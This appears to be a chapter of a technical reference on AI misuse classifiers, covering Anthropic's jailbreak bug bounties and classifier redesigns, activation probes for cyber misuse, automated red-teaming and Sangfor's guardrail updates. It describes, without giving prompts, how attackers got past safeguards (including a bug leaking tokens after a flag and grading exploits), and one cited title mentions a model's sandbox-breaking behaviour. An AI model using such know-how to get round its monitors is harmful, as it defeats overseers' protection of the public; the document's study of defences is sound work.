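To grade the replies, Anthropic had helpful-only models answer each question. A language model turned the information these answers shared into a rubric, a checklist of topics and expected details. Another model scored each reply an attacker submitted against the rubric. On one rubric with 12 items, the helpful-only models' answers averaged 9.2, so a reply needed 5 points to pass. For most of the programme, attackers could resubmit once after learning which of their replies had passed. If at least two replies in a report passed, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges from its logs and graded them again.

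Attackers submitted 113 reports. Anthropic excluded 17 as not applicable, nine for attacking the wrong subject and two because attackers had resubmitted them, which left 85. No report got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded answer, and only nine got it to answer more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unguarded answer, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the most successful attacker succeeded on six across all of their reports.

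One report had seemed to succeed on all ten. Anthropic traced this to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifier by itself would have missed this failure because the classifier had flagged the harmful content correctly.

Replies could also earn points under the rubric without being very useful, some because they were long and covered many topics. One scored 8 out of 12 although it only described ordinary laboratory work in general terms, and Anthropic's researchers judged it less useful for the harmful task than an answer from an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the most successful attackers had mainly exploited the grading. If so, the recorded successes overstate the danger. Their examples make this conclusion plausible, but Anthropic was reviewing results that reflected badly on its own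 product, and independent reviewers would have been more convincing.

The payment rule may also have concealed some danger, because an attacker who reached half the detail an unguarded model would give had already earned the reward for that question and had no financial reason to seek the rest. The choice of questions affected the results too. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. A developer could make a model look safer by choosing harder questions, so Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing ones that a real attacker would need to answer.

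A public challenge in February 2025 had a different outcome. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

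The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants had an automatic grader to check their progress, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally respond to accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

The grader, which was also Claude, made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one of the questions. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most participants tried again. Only four people had passed every level, so a few errors could have changed the list of winners. Anthropic therefore regraded submissions from the two people who had stopped one question short.

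### The cost of refusing 44% of traffic

The prototype in the bounty programme was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A classifier that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak, so the bounty results mean little without this refusal rate.

To reduce the refusal rate, Anthropic expanded the list of allowed topics, adjusted the thresholds, and used more training data and more varied rewordings. It also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the Sonnet it had used before. An improved classifier for the same subjects refused about 1.74% of traffic.

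The bounty hunters never attacked this improved version. Sharma and colleagues instead reran a tenth of the prompts from the programme. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with the original classifiers, compared with about 14% for Claude with only its safety training, and the improved version did better still. But people wrote those prompts to defeat the old classifiers, and many altered the questions to do so. Even the helpful-only model gave a passing answer to only about 16% of them. People attacking the new version would have adapted to it, so the rerun probably makes it look more secure than it was.

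Another version covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic.

Users who ask about chemistry would notice the classifier more. It blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry-related queries in a sample from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It also wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Professional chemists can therefore face a high refusal rate even when the average is low. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer questions, which suggests that some of the errors came from weakness in chemistry rather than from the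 rules.

### Judging the whole exchange, then screening twice

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system over several versions. The company started by judging each reply together with its prompt, because a reply can look harmless by itself but be harmful as an answer to a particular request. The old output classifier judged replies without the request. The new exchange classifier reads the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it. Attackers found serious flaws in it less than half as often per attempt as before, but it needed 50% more computing.

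To save money, Anthropic screens every exchange with a cheaper classifier, which passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but does not affect the user, so Anthropic can set the first threshold low.

The cost of such a system is easy to work out. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each classifier on all traffic, and e is the share of traffic that the first passes on, then:

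total cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's first two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or about 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of this, so reducing its compute would save far more than reducing the second stage's.

Anthropic therefore replaced the first classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a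 separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, so Anthropic averaged its score over 16 tokens at a time during training. Anthropic also gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise, training would have penalised the probe for giving a low score to the harmless start of a conversation that later turned harmful.

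In the final version, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With c₁ close to zero, the total compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of what the earlier two-stage version needed. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

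| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

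Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, compared with the 23.7% it reported in 2025 for a Sonnet model. Part of this improvement comes from the change of model, because Opus needs more computation than Sonnet, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage. But in the table's direct comparison of the systems, the final version also uses less than a twenty-fifth as much computation as the separate classifiers.

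The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct if measured from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the 0.38% came from a small sample and a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about 32%, and both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one. The strongest case for the final version is therefore that it uses less compute.

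### What a second check does to precision

The first stage of the final system sent about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage, which refused about 500 and cleared the other 99%. Anthropic describes the refused queries as harmless in its summary, but the figure in the paper includes all refusals, some of which were presumably correct. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, as in the invented example at the start of this reference, and the system refused them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes.

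In the invented example, suppose a second detector checks the conversations that the first one flagged. If it catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones, about 90 of the 95 harmful conversations and about 50 of the 1,000 benign ones remain flagged.

| | Harmful | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first stage | 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
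| After the second stage | about 90 | about 50 | about 64% |

At five minutes each, reviewing the remaining 140 conversations would take about 12 hours instead of 91. In exchange, the system misses ten harmful conversations instead of five. In general, if r₁ and r₂ are the recall of each stage, f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates and b the base rate:

precision = r₁r₂b / (r₁r₂b + f₁f₂(1 − b))

This formula assumes that the second stage's errors do not depend on the first's, which is often too optimistic for benign conversations. A question that one detector wrongly flags, perhaps because it mentions a dangerous chemical for a good reason, may well trigger another. If the second detector wrongly flagged 30% of the first's false alarms instead of 5%, about 300 benign conversations would remain flagged and precision would be only 23%.

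Shared errors have the opposite effect on harmful conversations. If the second detector misses only the five that the first already missed, it catches the other 95. Ideally, two detectors in sequence would make different mistakes on benign conversations and the same mistakes on harmful ones, but this is hard to arrange.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their detectors' scores on attempted jailbreaks. The probe's scores correlated less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This helps explain why the probe and the classifier together caught more attacks than either did alone. But the comparison used attacks, so it is little evidence of whether the detectors raise false alarms on the same benign conversations. In any case, the two stages are not independent, because the probe's score makes up more than half of the final score.

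The first stage also limits what the system can catch, because the second stage checks only the conversations that the first one flags. Anthropic's low threshold for flagging makes misses less likely but gives the second stage more conversations to check. If the first stage in the invented example flagged 55,000 benign conversations instead of 1,000, the second would have to clear 99.9% of them, instead of 95%, to leave the same 50 still flagged.

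### Bounties in 2026

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no attack that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four attacks had done so against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours, and one had against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

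One vulnerability is too few to measure a rate precisely. If the final system had been as weak as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result suggests an improvement but does not establish one, and it does not distinguish the final system's rate from those of the two versions before it. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because the calculation treats every attempt as independent, and at about 114 attempts an hour, many were probably small variations on the same idea.

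Bounty hunters can also miss flaws that other testers find. Nobody in the programme found an attack that made the earlier two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters may not think the reward justifies weeks of work.

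*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's later campaigns offered up to $35,000. Anthropic also corrected the weakness in its original payment rule by adding a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. It shifted rewards from narrow attacks to universal ones, and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, which improved the reports.

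Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a permanent version that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak concerning biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to publish their attacks, the test questions or details of the classifiers. This secrecy keeps successful attacks away from people who would misuse them, but outsiders mostly have to trust the company's account of the results, whereas in 2022 anyone could download the attacks and regrade them.

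Anthropic also made the screening much stricter for some subjects when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the company had introduced its cheaper filtering system earlier in the year. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work found no universal jailbreak, but it did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. Other outside testers had a few successes, and Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* notes that Britain's AI safety institute had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak.

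As with the 2025 prototype, some of this resistance came from blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign, so that an attack which gets slightly past the classifier still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. SecurityWeek reported that at most 5% of early sessions set off a classifier. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, which counts single queries and covers fewer subjects, but it shows how much a user's experience depends on where the company sets the boundary.

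After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic began to change how it grades such reports. A rubric based on an unguarded model measures how much an attack extracts from that model, but not whether the information was already easy to get. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 that takes this into account. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which makes it harder for the company to play down an embarrassing report.

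The same jailbreak can therefore receive different ratings at different times. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

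## Stress tests written by machines: telling cyber attack from cyber defence

Bounty hunters supply attacks, but a classifier for cyber misuse also needs examples of honest security work, which often looks much the same. Reflection AI needed both to train a detector for its model, Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used language models to stage thousands of sessions in which a user asks an AI agent for help attacking or defending a computer system. The record of a session, or trace, contains the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its result. A typical trace in the test set has about 19,000 tokens, and the longest has 221,000.

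### One objective, many sessions

Each machine-written trace starts from a seed that states what the user wants and describes the environment in which the agent will work, perhaps a developer's computer or a power-plant server connected to several others. The pipeline sets everything else separately, including the software that connects the model to its tools, the model itself, the user's persona and persistence, and the length of the session. The same objective can therefore appear as a blunt request to one model and as a long conversation with another. The researchers can also change one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

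The seeds cover techniques from two public references on hacking, MITRE ATT&CK and HackTricks. Writing a patch always counts as a harmless objective, and stealing credentials always counts as a harmful one. Scanning a network or running a penetration test (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses) is harmful only if the purpose is malicious. Whoever writes the seed decides the purpose, so the company can generate as many harmless and harmful sessions as it needs. With production traffic, it would have to wait for such sessions to occur and then guess what the users wanted.

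A red-teaming model plays the user, adapts to the agent's replies and can return to an earlier point to try a different continuation. The agent's tools either run in an isolated container or are simulated by another model, which generates their output. Simulation takes fewer resources and can represent environments that would be hard to rebuild, but in a long session the generated output may contradict earlier events.

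This red teamer got Beam to break the company's policy on half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each, while an older automated method needed 131 to reach half. After 256 queries, the red teamer had succeeded on 84% of the objectives and the older method on 54%. Failed attacks are useful too, because a refusal is a harmless reply that the detector should learn not to flag.

Machine-written traces made up only a third of the final collection of about 65,000. Just over half was "deployment data", whose origin Alfano and colleagues do not explain, and the rest came from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake.

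### Why the labels apply to chunks

A session may begin with ordinary maintenance, include one harmful request and end with a refusal, so a single label for the whole trace would be too coarse. A language model judge instead divides each trace into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A chunk can include both the agent's reasoning and the command it leads to, so an alert raised during the reasoning, before the agent acts, counts as correct.

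To label a chunk, the judge works through a fixed set of branching questions about the company's cyber policy, using the conversation up to that point. If an answer is uncertain, it moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if every remaining branch leads to the same answer. Otherwise, the chunk stays in the training data as unlabelled context.

To test whether this effort was worthwhile, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical detectors, one on chunk labels and one on whole-trace labels. They scored each detector on how well it separated harmful from benign items while its false-positive rate was 10% or less:

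score = ½ × (1 + (A − 0.005) / (0.1 − 0.005))

Here A is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, for false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. Random guessing gives an area of 0.005 and a score of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives an area of 0.1 and a score of 1. In one pair, the detector trained on chunks scored 0.90 at locating harmful requests and 0.86 at locating harmful assistance, while the one trained on whole traces scored 0.64 and 0.61. The whole-trace detector was slightly better at deciding whether a trace contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The other two pairs followed the same pattern. Chunk labels therefore matter most to a developer who wants to interrupt a session at the right moment, and much less to one who reviews accounts afterwards.

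### A probe with a memory

Reflection AI's detector, Iris Cyber Probe, scores each token from the model's activations, as Anthropic's linear probe does, but it also keeps a running memory. At each token it takes 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam, compresses them into 64 features and uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers. A weighted sum of those 128 numbers then gives a harm score between 0 and 1.

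The highest-scoring tokens count most in training, as they do with Anthropic's probe. In a benign chunk, this lowers the score most likely to cause a false alarm.

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with a simpler probe without memory and with three general-purpose language models that read each chunk and its context. They set every detector's thresholds so that it flagged about 5% of the benign traces in a separate validation set. The table gives the results on 6,282 new traces.

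| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Benign chunks flagged | Harmful traces caught | Benign traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The paper's summary emphasises the probe's 93.1% against Kimi K3's 72.7%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the probe also flagged more benign chunks. The probe still leads when false positives are held to the same range, scoring 0.88 against 0.78. But the two are almost equal at detecting only whether a session contains harm.

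The probe is also slower to alert than its recall suggests. Its first alert came after the first harmful chunk in 795 of the 2,828 harmful traces (28%), and it never alerted in another 168. The language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates on isolated requests outside a long session.

Nearly half of the test traces contain harm, so precision in real use would be much lower than in the test. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the probe kept its detection and false-alarm rates from the test set, only 1.7% of flagged sessions would be harmful. But the benign test traces were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 benign coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents, the probe flagged only 0.56%, which would raise precision to about 14%. At a stricter setting, it flagged 0.09% of these sessions and caught 80% of harmful test traces,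 which would raise precision to about 47%. This last figure is uncertain because it depends on only three false alarms.

The probe's main advantage is that it needs little computation. Alfano and colleagues estimate about 688,000 operations per token, or about 28 billion for an average test trace of 41,000 tokens. By the paper's rule of thumb, Beam needs about 46 billion operations for a single token. Kimi K3 needs about 300,000 times as many operations per token as the probe, and it has to consult the earlier conversation again for every chunk.

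Serving real users adds overhead that this count leaves out. When the probe shared one of Beam's four processors, output with 64 simultaneous users fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The 0.6% loss of output reported in the paper's summary required a fifth processor, which is a quarter more hardware.

### How far to trust a model's labels

All of these results depend on the judge's labels. The same workflow labelled the training and test data, so if the judge consistently mislabels some kind of request, the probe can learn the mistake and the test will count it as correct. Alfano and colleagues do not report how often the judge agreed with human security experts, which would be the most direct check.

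The probe flagged 21% of the chunks that the judge had labelled benign in traces that contained harm elsewhere, compared with 0.8% in wholly benign traces. When the researchers read flagged chunks from the harmful traces, many seemed to be harmful after all. The disputed chunks in these traces make up about 96% of the probe's apparent false positives. If half of them were really harmful, the probe's precision on chunks would rise from about 70% to about 85%.

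This inspection could only make the probe look better, because the researchers checked only chunks that the probe had flagged and the judge had labelled benign. They could not find harm that both had missed, or legitimate work that both had flagged as harmful. To find those errors, experts would have to label a random sample without seeing either result.

The judge also left fewer than one in 1,000 of the test set's requests and replies unlabelled, although the workflow allowed it to abstain. Anthropic's human raters in 2022 often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, and cyber requests are hardly easier to judge. The branching questions may make the judge's labels more consistent, but those labels could still be wrong.

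Kimi K3, GLM and DeepSeek received the same policy prompt, but each flagged between 52% and 73% of the chunks that the judge labelled harmful. The judge's labels may well be better, because it used several calls per label and the other models used one. Still, replacing the judge with one of these models would produce a noticeably different dataset from the same written rules.

Model graders also determine which attacks enter a dataset. One model determined when Reflection AI's red teamer had succeeded, and Gray Swan's judge did the same for a separate set of attacks on Beam. In that set, 1,282 of 15,507 attacks (8.27%) succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, the probe missed 87, which would reduce the success rate to 0.56%. As with Anthropic's rerun of old bounty prompts, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new detector.

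### Generated attacks resemble one another

The number of machine-written traces overstates their variety. The 2,145 machine-written traces in the test set belong to just 290 groups of related conversations, about seven to a group, while the other 4,137 traces belong to more than 3,300 groups. Alfano and colleagues kept each group together when they divided the data, so the probe could not be trained on one version of a conversation and tested on another.

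Even so, the machine-written traces were easier to classify. At the stricter setting, the probe caught 92% of the harmful ones, but only 73% of those in the deployment data. The researchers then trained one probe on machine-written traces alone and another on a mixture of all the sources, with roughly equal numbers of chunks. The table uses the score where 0.5 means chance.

| Training data | Score on machine-written traces | Score on deployment and vendor traces |
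|---|---|---|
| Machine-written only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixture | 0.930 | 0.836 |

The mixture barely reduced performance on the machine-written traces and greatly improved it on traces from other sources. Changes within the pipeline, by contrast, made little difference. A probe trained on simulated tools worked almost as well on real ones, and one trained on direct requests worked almost as well on adversarial ones. The factors that the pipeline can vary are apparently not the main ones that separate its sessions from those of other sources. A developer who tested only on new traces from the same pipeline would have missed the problem.

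The seed prompts may be one cause. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoRed* that attacks made by rewriting seed prompts stay close to the originals in meaning. Their system instead starts from descriptions of imaginary people and asks a model to write a harmful request from each person's point of view. A second model predicts whether each request will succeed, and the system sends weak ones back for improvement. The hardest set drew harmful answers from GPT-4o 82% of the time, according to an automated judge, while four older sets written by people did so at most 3% of the time.

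That success rate is poor evidence of variety, because the system kept only the prompts it expected to work. A plot of the prompts' meanings is better evidence, because AutoRed's prompts lie apart from those of the seed-based methods. But prompts can differ from the old datasets without being any closer to what real attackers write.

OpenAI approached the same problem by training its red-teaming model with rewards for attacks that differ from its previous attempts. The model can still explore only the goals that people or other models have given it.

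Repetition matters less if a defence learned from one kind of attack also works against others. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack a model with several automated methods, train it on the attacks that succeed, and repeat. They accept an update only if it makes the model safer without making it much worse at following instructions or much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Across four models, the average success rate of an attack method not used in training fell from 86% to 31%. This is encouraging evidence that the defence works against unfamiliar attacks, although those attacks were also automated.

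Automation may already find more weaknesses than people do. Anthropic aimed to develop a red-teaming method that outperforms the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined, and in October 2026 it announced that it had met this goal early with an automated system. This is a strong reason to use generated attacks to find weaknesses. But for estimating how a detector will perform on real users, the results from Reflection AI support using a smaller, more varied collection rather than a larger one from a single pipeline.

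### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Better data would not remove every error, because the text of a cyber request often doesn't show whether its purpose is legitimate. In one of Reflection AI's machine-written traces, a user tells an agent to erase a billing system's records beyond recovery, as part of routine "offboarding". The judge labelled the request harmful and the probe flagged it. Kimi K3 did not flag it, scoring it 55 out of 100 against a threshold of 63. A company really retiring a billing system might give an agent much the same instructions.

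Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories, mainly by the kind of work involved.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
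| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals routinely do high-risk work, and that its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and who authorised it. A prompt does not reliably show either, since an attacker can claim to have permission. The categories therefore let a reviewer triage a request without guessing at intent, but Anthropic knows that they also block honest testers, just as the biology rules block vaccine researchers.

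### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A developer can limit the harm from these errors by sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced this arrangement in June. When a classifier flags a cyber request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. An honest user still gets help, while an attacker loses access to whatever Fable can do that Opus cannot. The attacker may still get considerable help, since CyberScoop points out that Opus 4.8 has impressive, though not unique, dual-use cyber skills.

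Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions flagged covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cyber. It includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US treated it as a false-positive rate and objected that legitimate security prompts had set off the safeguards far more often in testing. The figure and the practitioner's observation can both be accurate. If 2% of all sessions were security work and the classifiers diverted half of them, that would add only one percentage point to the overall figure.

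The rate has since moved in both directions. To stop the bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic described as equally strong. None of these comparisons shows what share of harmless cyber requests the classifiers still block.

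Anthropic's billing rules indirectly suggest that its classifiers have a higher false-positive rate for cyber than for some other categories. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest: biology, attempts to copy the model, and the development of advanced language models. Cyber is not among them, and the company tells users to expect high rates of switching in security work. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a document that mentions an attack can trigger them even if the user's question is innocent.

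Switching also complicates independent testing. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Checking who is asking

Verified access supplies some of the information that a prompt lacks. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security work with its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. One tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply, and may have to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

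Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and only organisations can apply. A company's own testing team must show evidence of its security programme and its members' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower. A third tier, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, involves a review with the US government. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

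OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5, with a default level for secure coding, a second for verified defensive work and a specialised model for authorised attacks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company reroutes some flagged requests to another model, which may occasionally affect legitimate or even unrelated work, and it wants very few users to need verification.

These checks verify who users are more reliably than what they are doing. A classifier cannot determine from a tester's promise to get permission whether the tester may attack the system in a given request. An unauthorized person can also gain access to an approved account, which is presumably why Anthropic requires strong login security and short-lived access keys, and keeps most participants' data to monitor for misuse.

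The evidence that Anthropic accepts also favours established firms. A small testing company without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, and an independent researcher cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled. Alongside verification, Anthropic is trying a less formal approach that uses signals of how far it can trust an account to help reduce false positives on its Opus models. It warns verified users that its models and classifiers may still block work that their tier allows.

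## Turning a deployed filter's mistakes into tests: Sangfor's guardrail

A deployed filter will misjudge some of what people write, and those mistakes are a source of test cases. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail that classifies requests as harmful or benign. In August 2026, its researchers described how they had spent the spring updating the guardrail using its errors on customers' traffic. The filter is small, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Sangfor had first trained it on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English.

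OpenAI did something similar years earlier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes how the company scored 500,000 samples of production traffic in each round and used the scores to choose which to label. About 40% of the chosen samples contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of random ones, so the same amount of labelling found about 12 times as many examples of it.

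A filter also needs updates because attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed jailbreak classifier eventually becomes ineffective, and kept one up to date by retraining it on its own most confident predictions. This takes little effort, but it assumes that attacks stay somewhat consistent over time, and the retraining may reinforce the classifier's confident mistakes. Sangfor has people confirm each new threat instead.

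### From a missed request to a new filter

An update starts when Sangfor's monitoring system finds a kind of harmful request that the filter has let through. It may be a familiar harm in a new disguise, or a harm that the training data never covered. The company's blue team (its defensive security staff) confirms the threat and prepares a description of what belongs to it and what only resembles it, with at least 30 examples from real traffic. This takes about two hours and is usually the only human work before the final release review. Sangfor keeps this step partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

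A language model then generates about 4,000 harmful and benign examples, drawing on a pool of more than 100,000 requests that the blue team has labelled. When the model disguises a request from the pool, the disguised version keeps the original label.

Another model checks the labels. Simply asking it whether an example is harmful works badly, because a betting guide and a warning against gambling can share most of their words, and the model tends to flag both or clear both. So Sangfor's system turns the blue team's description into two sets of instructions. With one set, the model looks for harmless material among the examples labelled harmful, and with the other, it looks for disguised harm among those labelled benign.

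The current filter then judges each remaining example eight times. An example counts as hard if the filter gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard example and adds a smaller number of easy ones.

Including the easy examples in training made the filter more accurate. In the gambling round, a filter trained without them caught 89.9% of the harmful test cases and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign ones. With them, it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. Sangfor explains that hard examples come mostly from one side of the boundary. The sizes of its training sets imply that about 1,520 of the 2,080 hard gambling examples were harmful, so a filter trained only on its mistakes would learn from an unbalanced set. Sangfor reports that leaving out the easy examples lowered the score by eight or nine points for both threats it tested this way,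 but one of the two scores seems to be a misprint, because the detection and false-alarm rates beside it imply a drop of about five points.

Each round trains a fresh filter on the examples retained from all rounds, so that it still detects earlier threats. The new filter goes into service if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the system generates new examples. Any other filter that fails gets extra training that penalises missed harm more than false alarms. After a second failure, people take over.

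Most rounds take about 16 hours, and those with the extra training take 24. The blue team used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. Sangfor describes the new time as roughly a fifth of the old, which is true only of the slowest manual cases. The number of threats handled each month about doubled, from three or four to seven, though this also depends on how many threats appear. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats in the period and failed on an attack in a language that its example-writing models handle poorly.

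### Nine test sets and one score

Sangfor released six test sets from production traffic, each covering one of the threats in its updates. Three cover ways of disguising harmful requests. The others cover false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling. Each set combines harmful requests the filter missed with benign ones it wrongly flagged. Where traffic supplied too few benign cases, the blue team wrote more that were close to the boundary between benign and harmful.

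The sets must also contain many requests that the original filter judged correctly, since it caught 97% of the harmful cases that use the second disguise. The scores therefore depend on how Sangfor chose to mix these requests with the filter's mistakes.

Three other sets reproduce published attacks, one for each disguise, and contain only harmful cases. Sangfor added them to check that the filter had not just learned quirks of its customers' traffic.

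Sangfor reports results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful cases caught, FP the number of benign cases wrongly flagged and FN the number of harmful cases missed. The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in Sangfor's results. The formula does not include benign cases that the filter correctly lets through.

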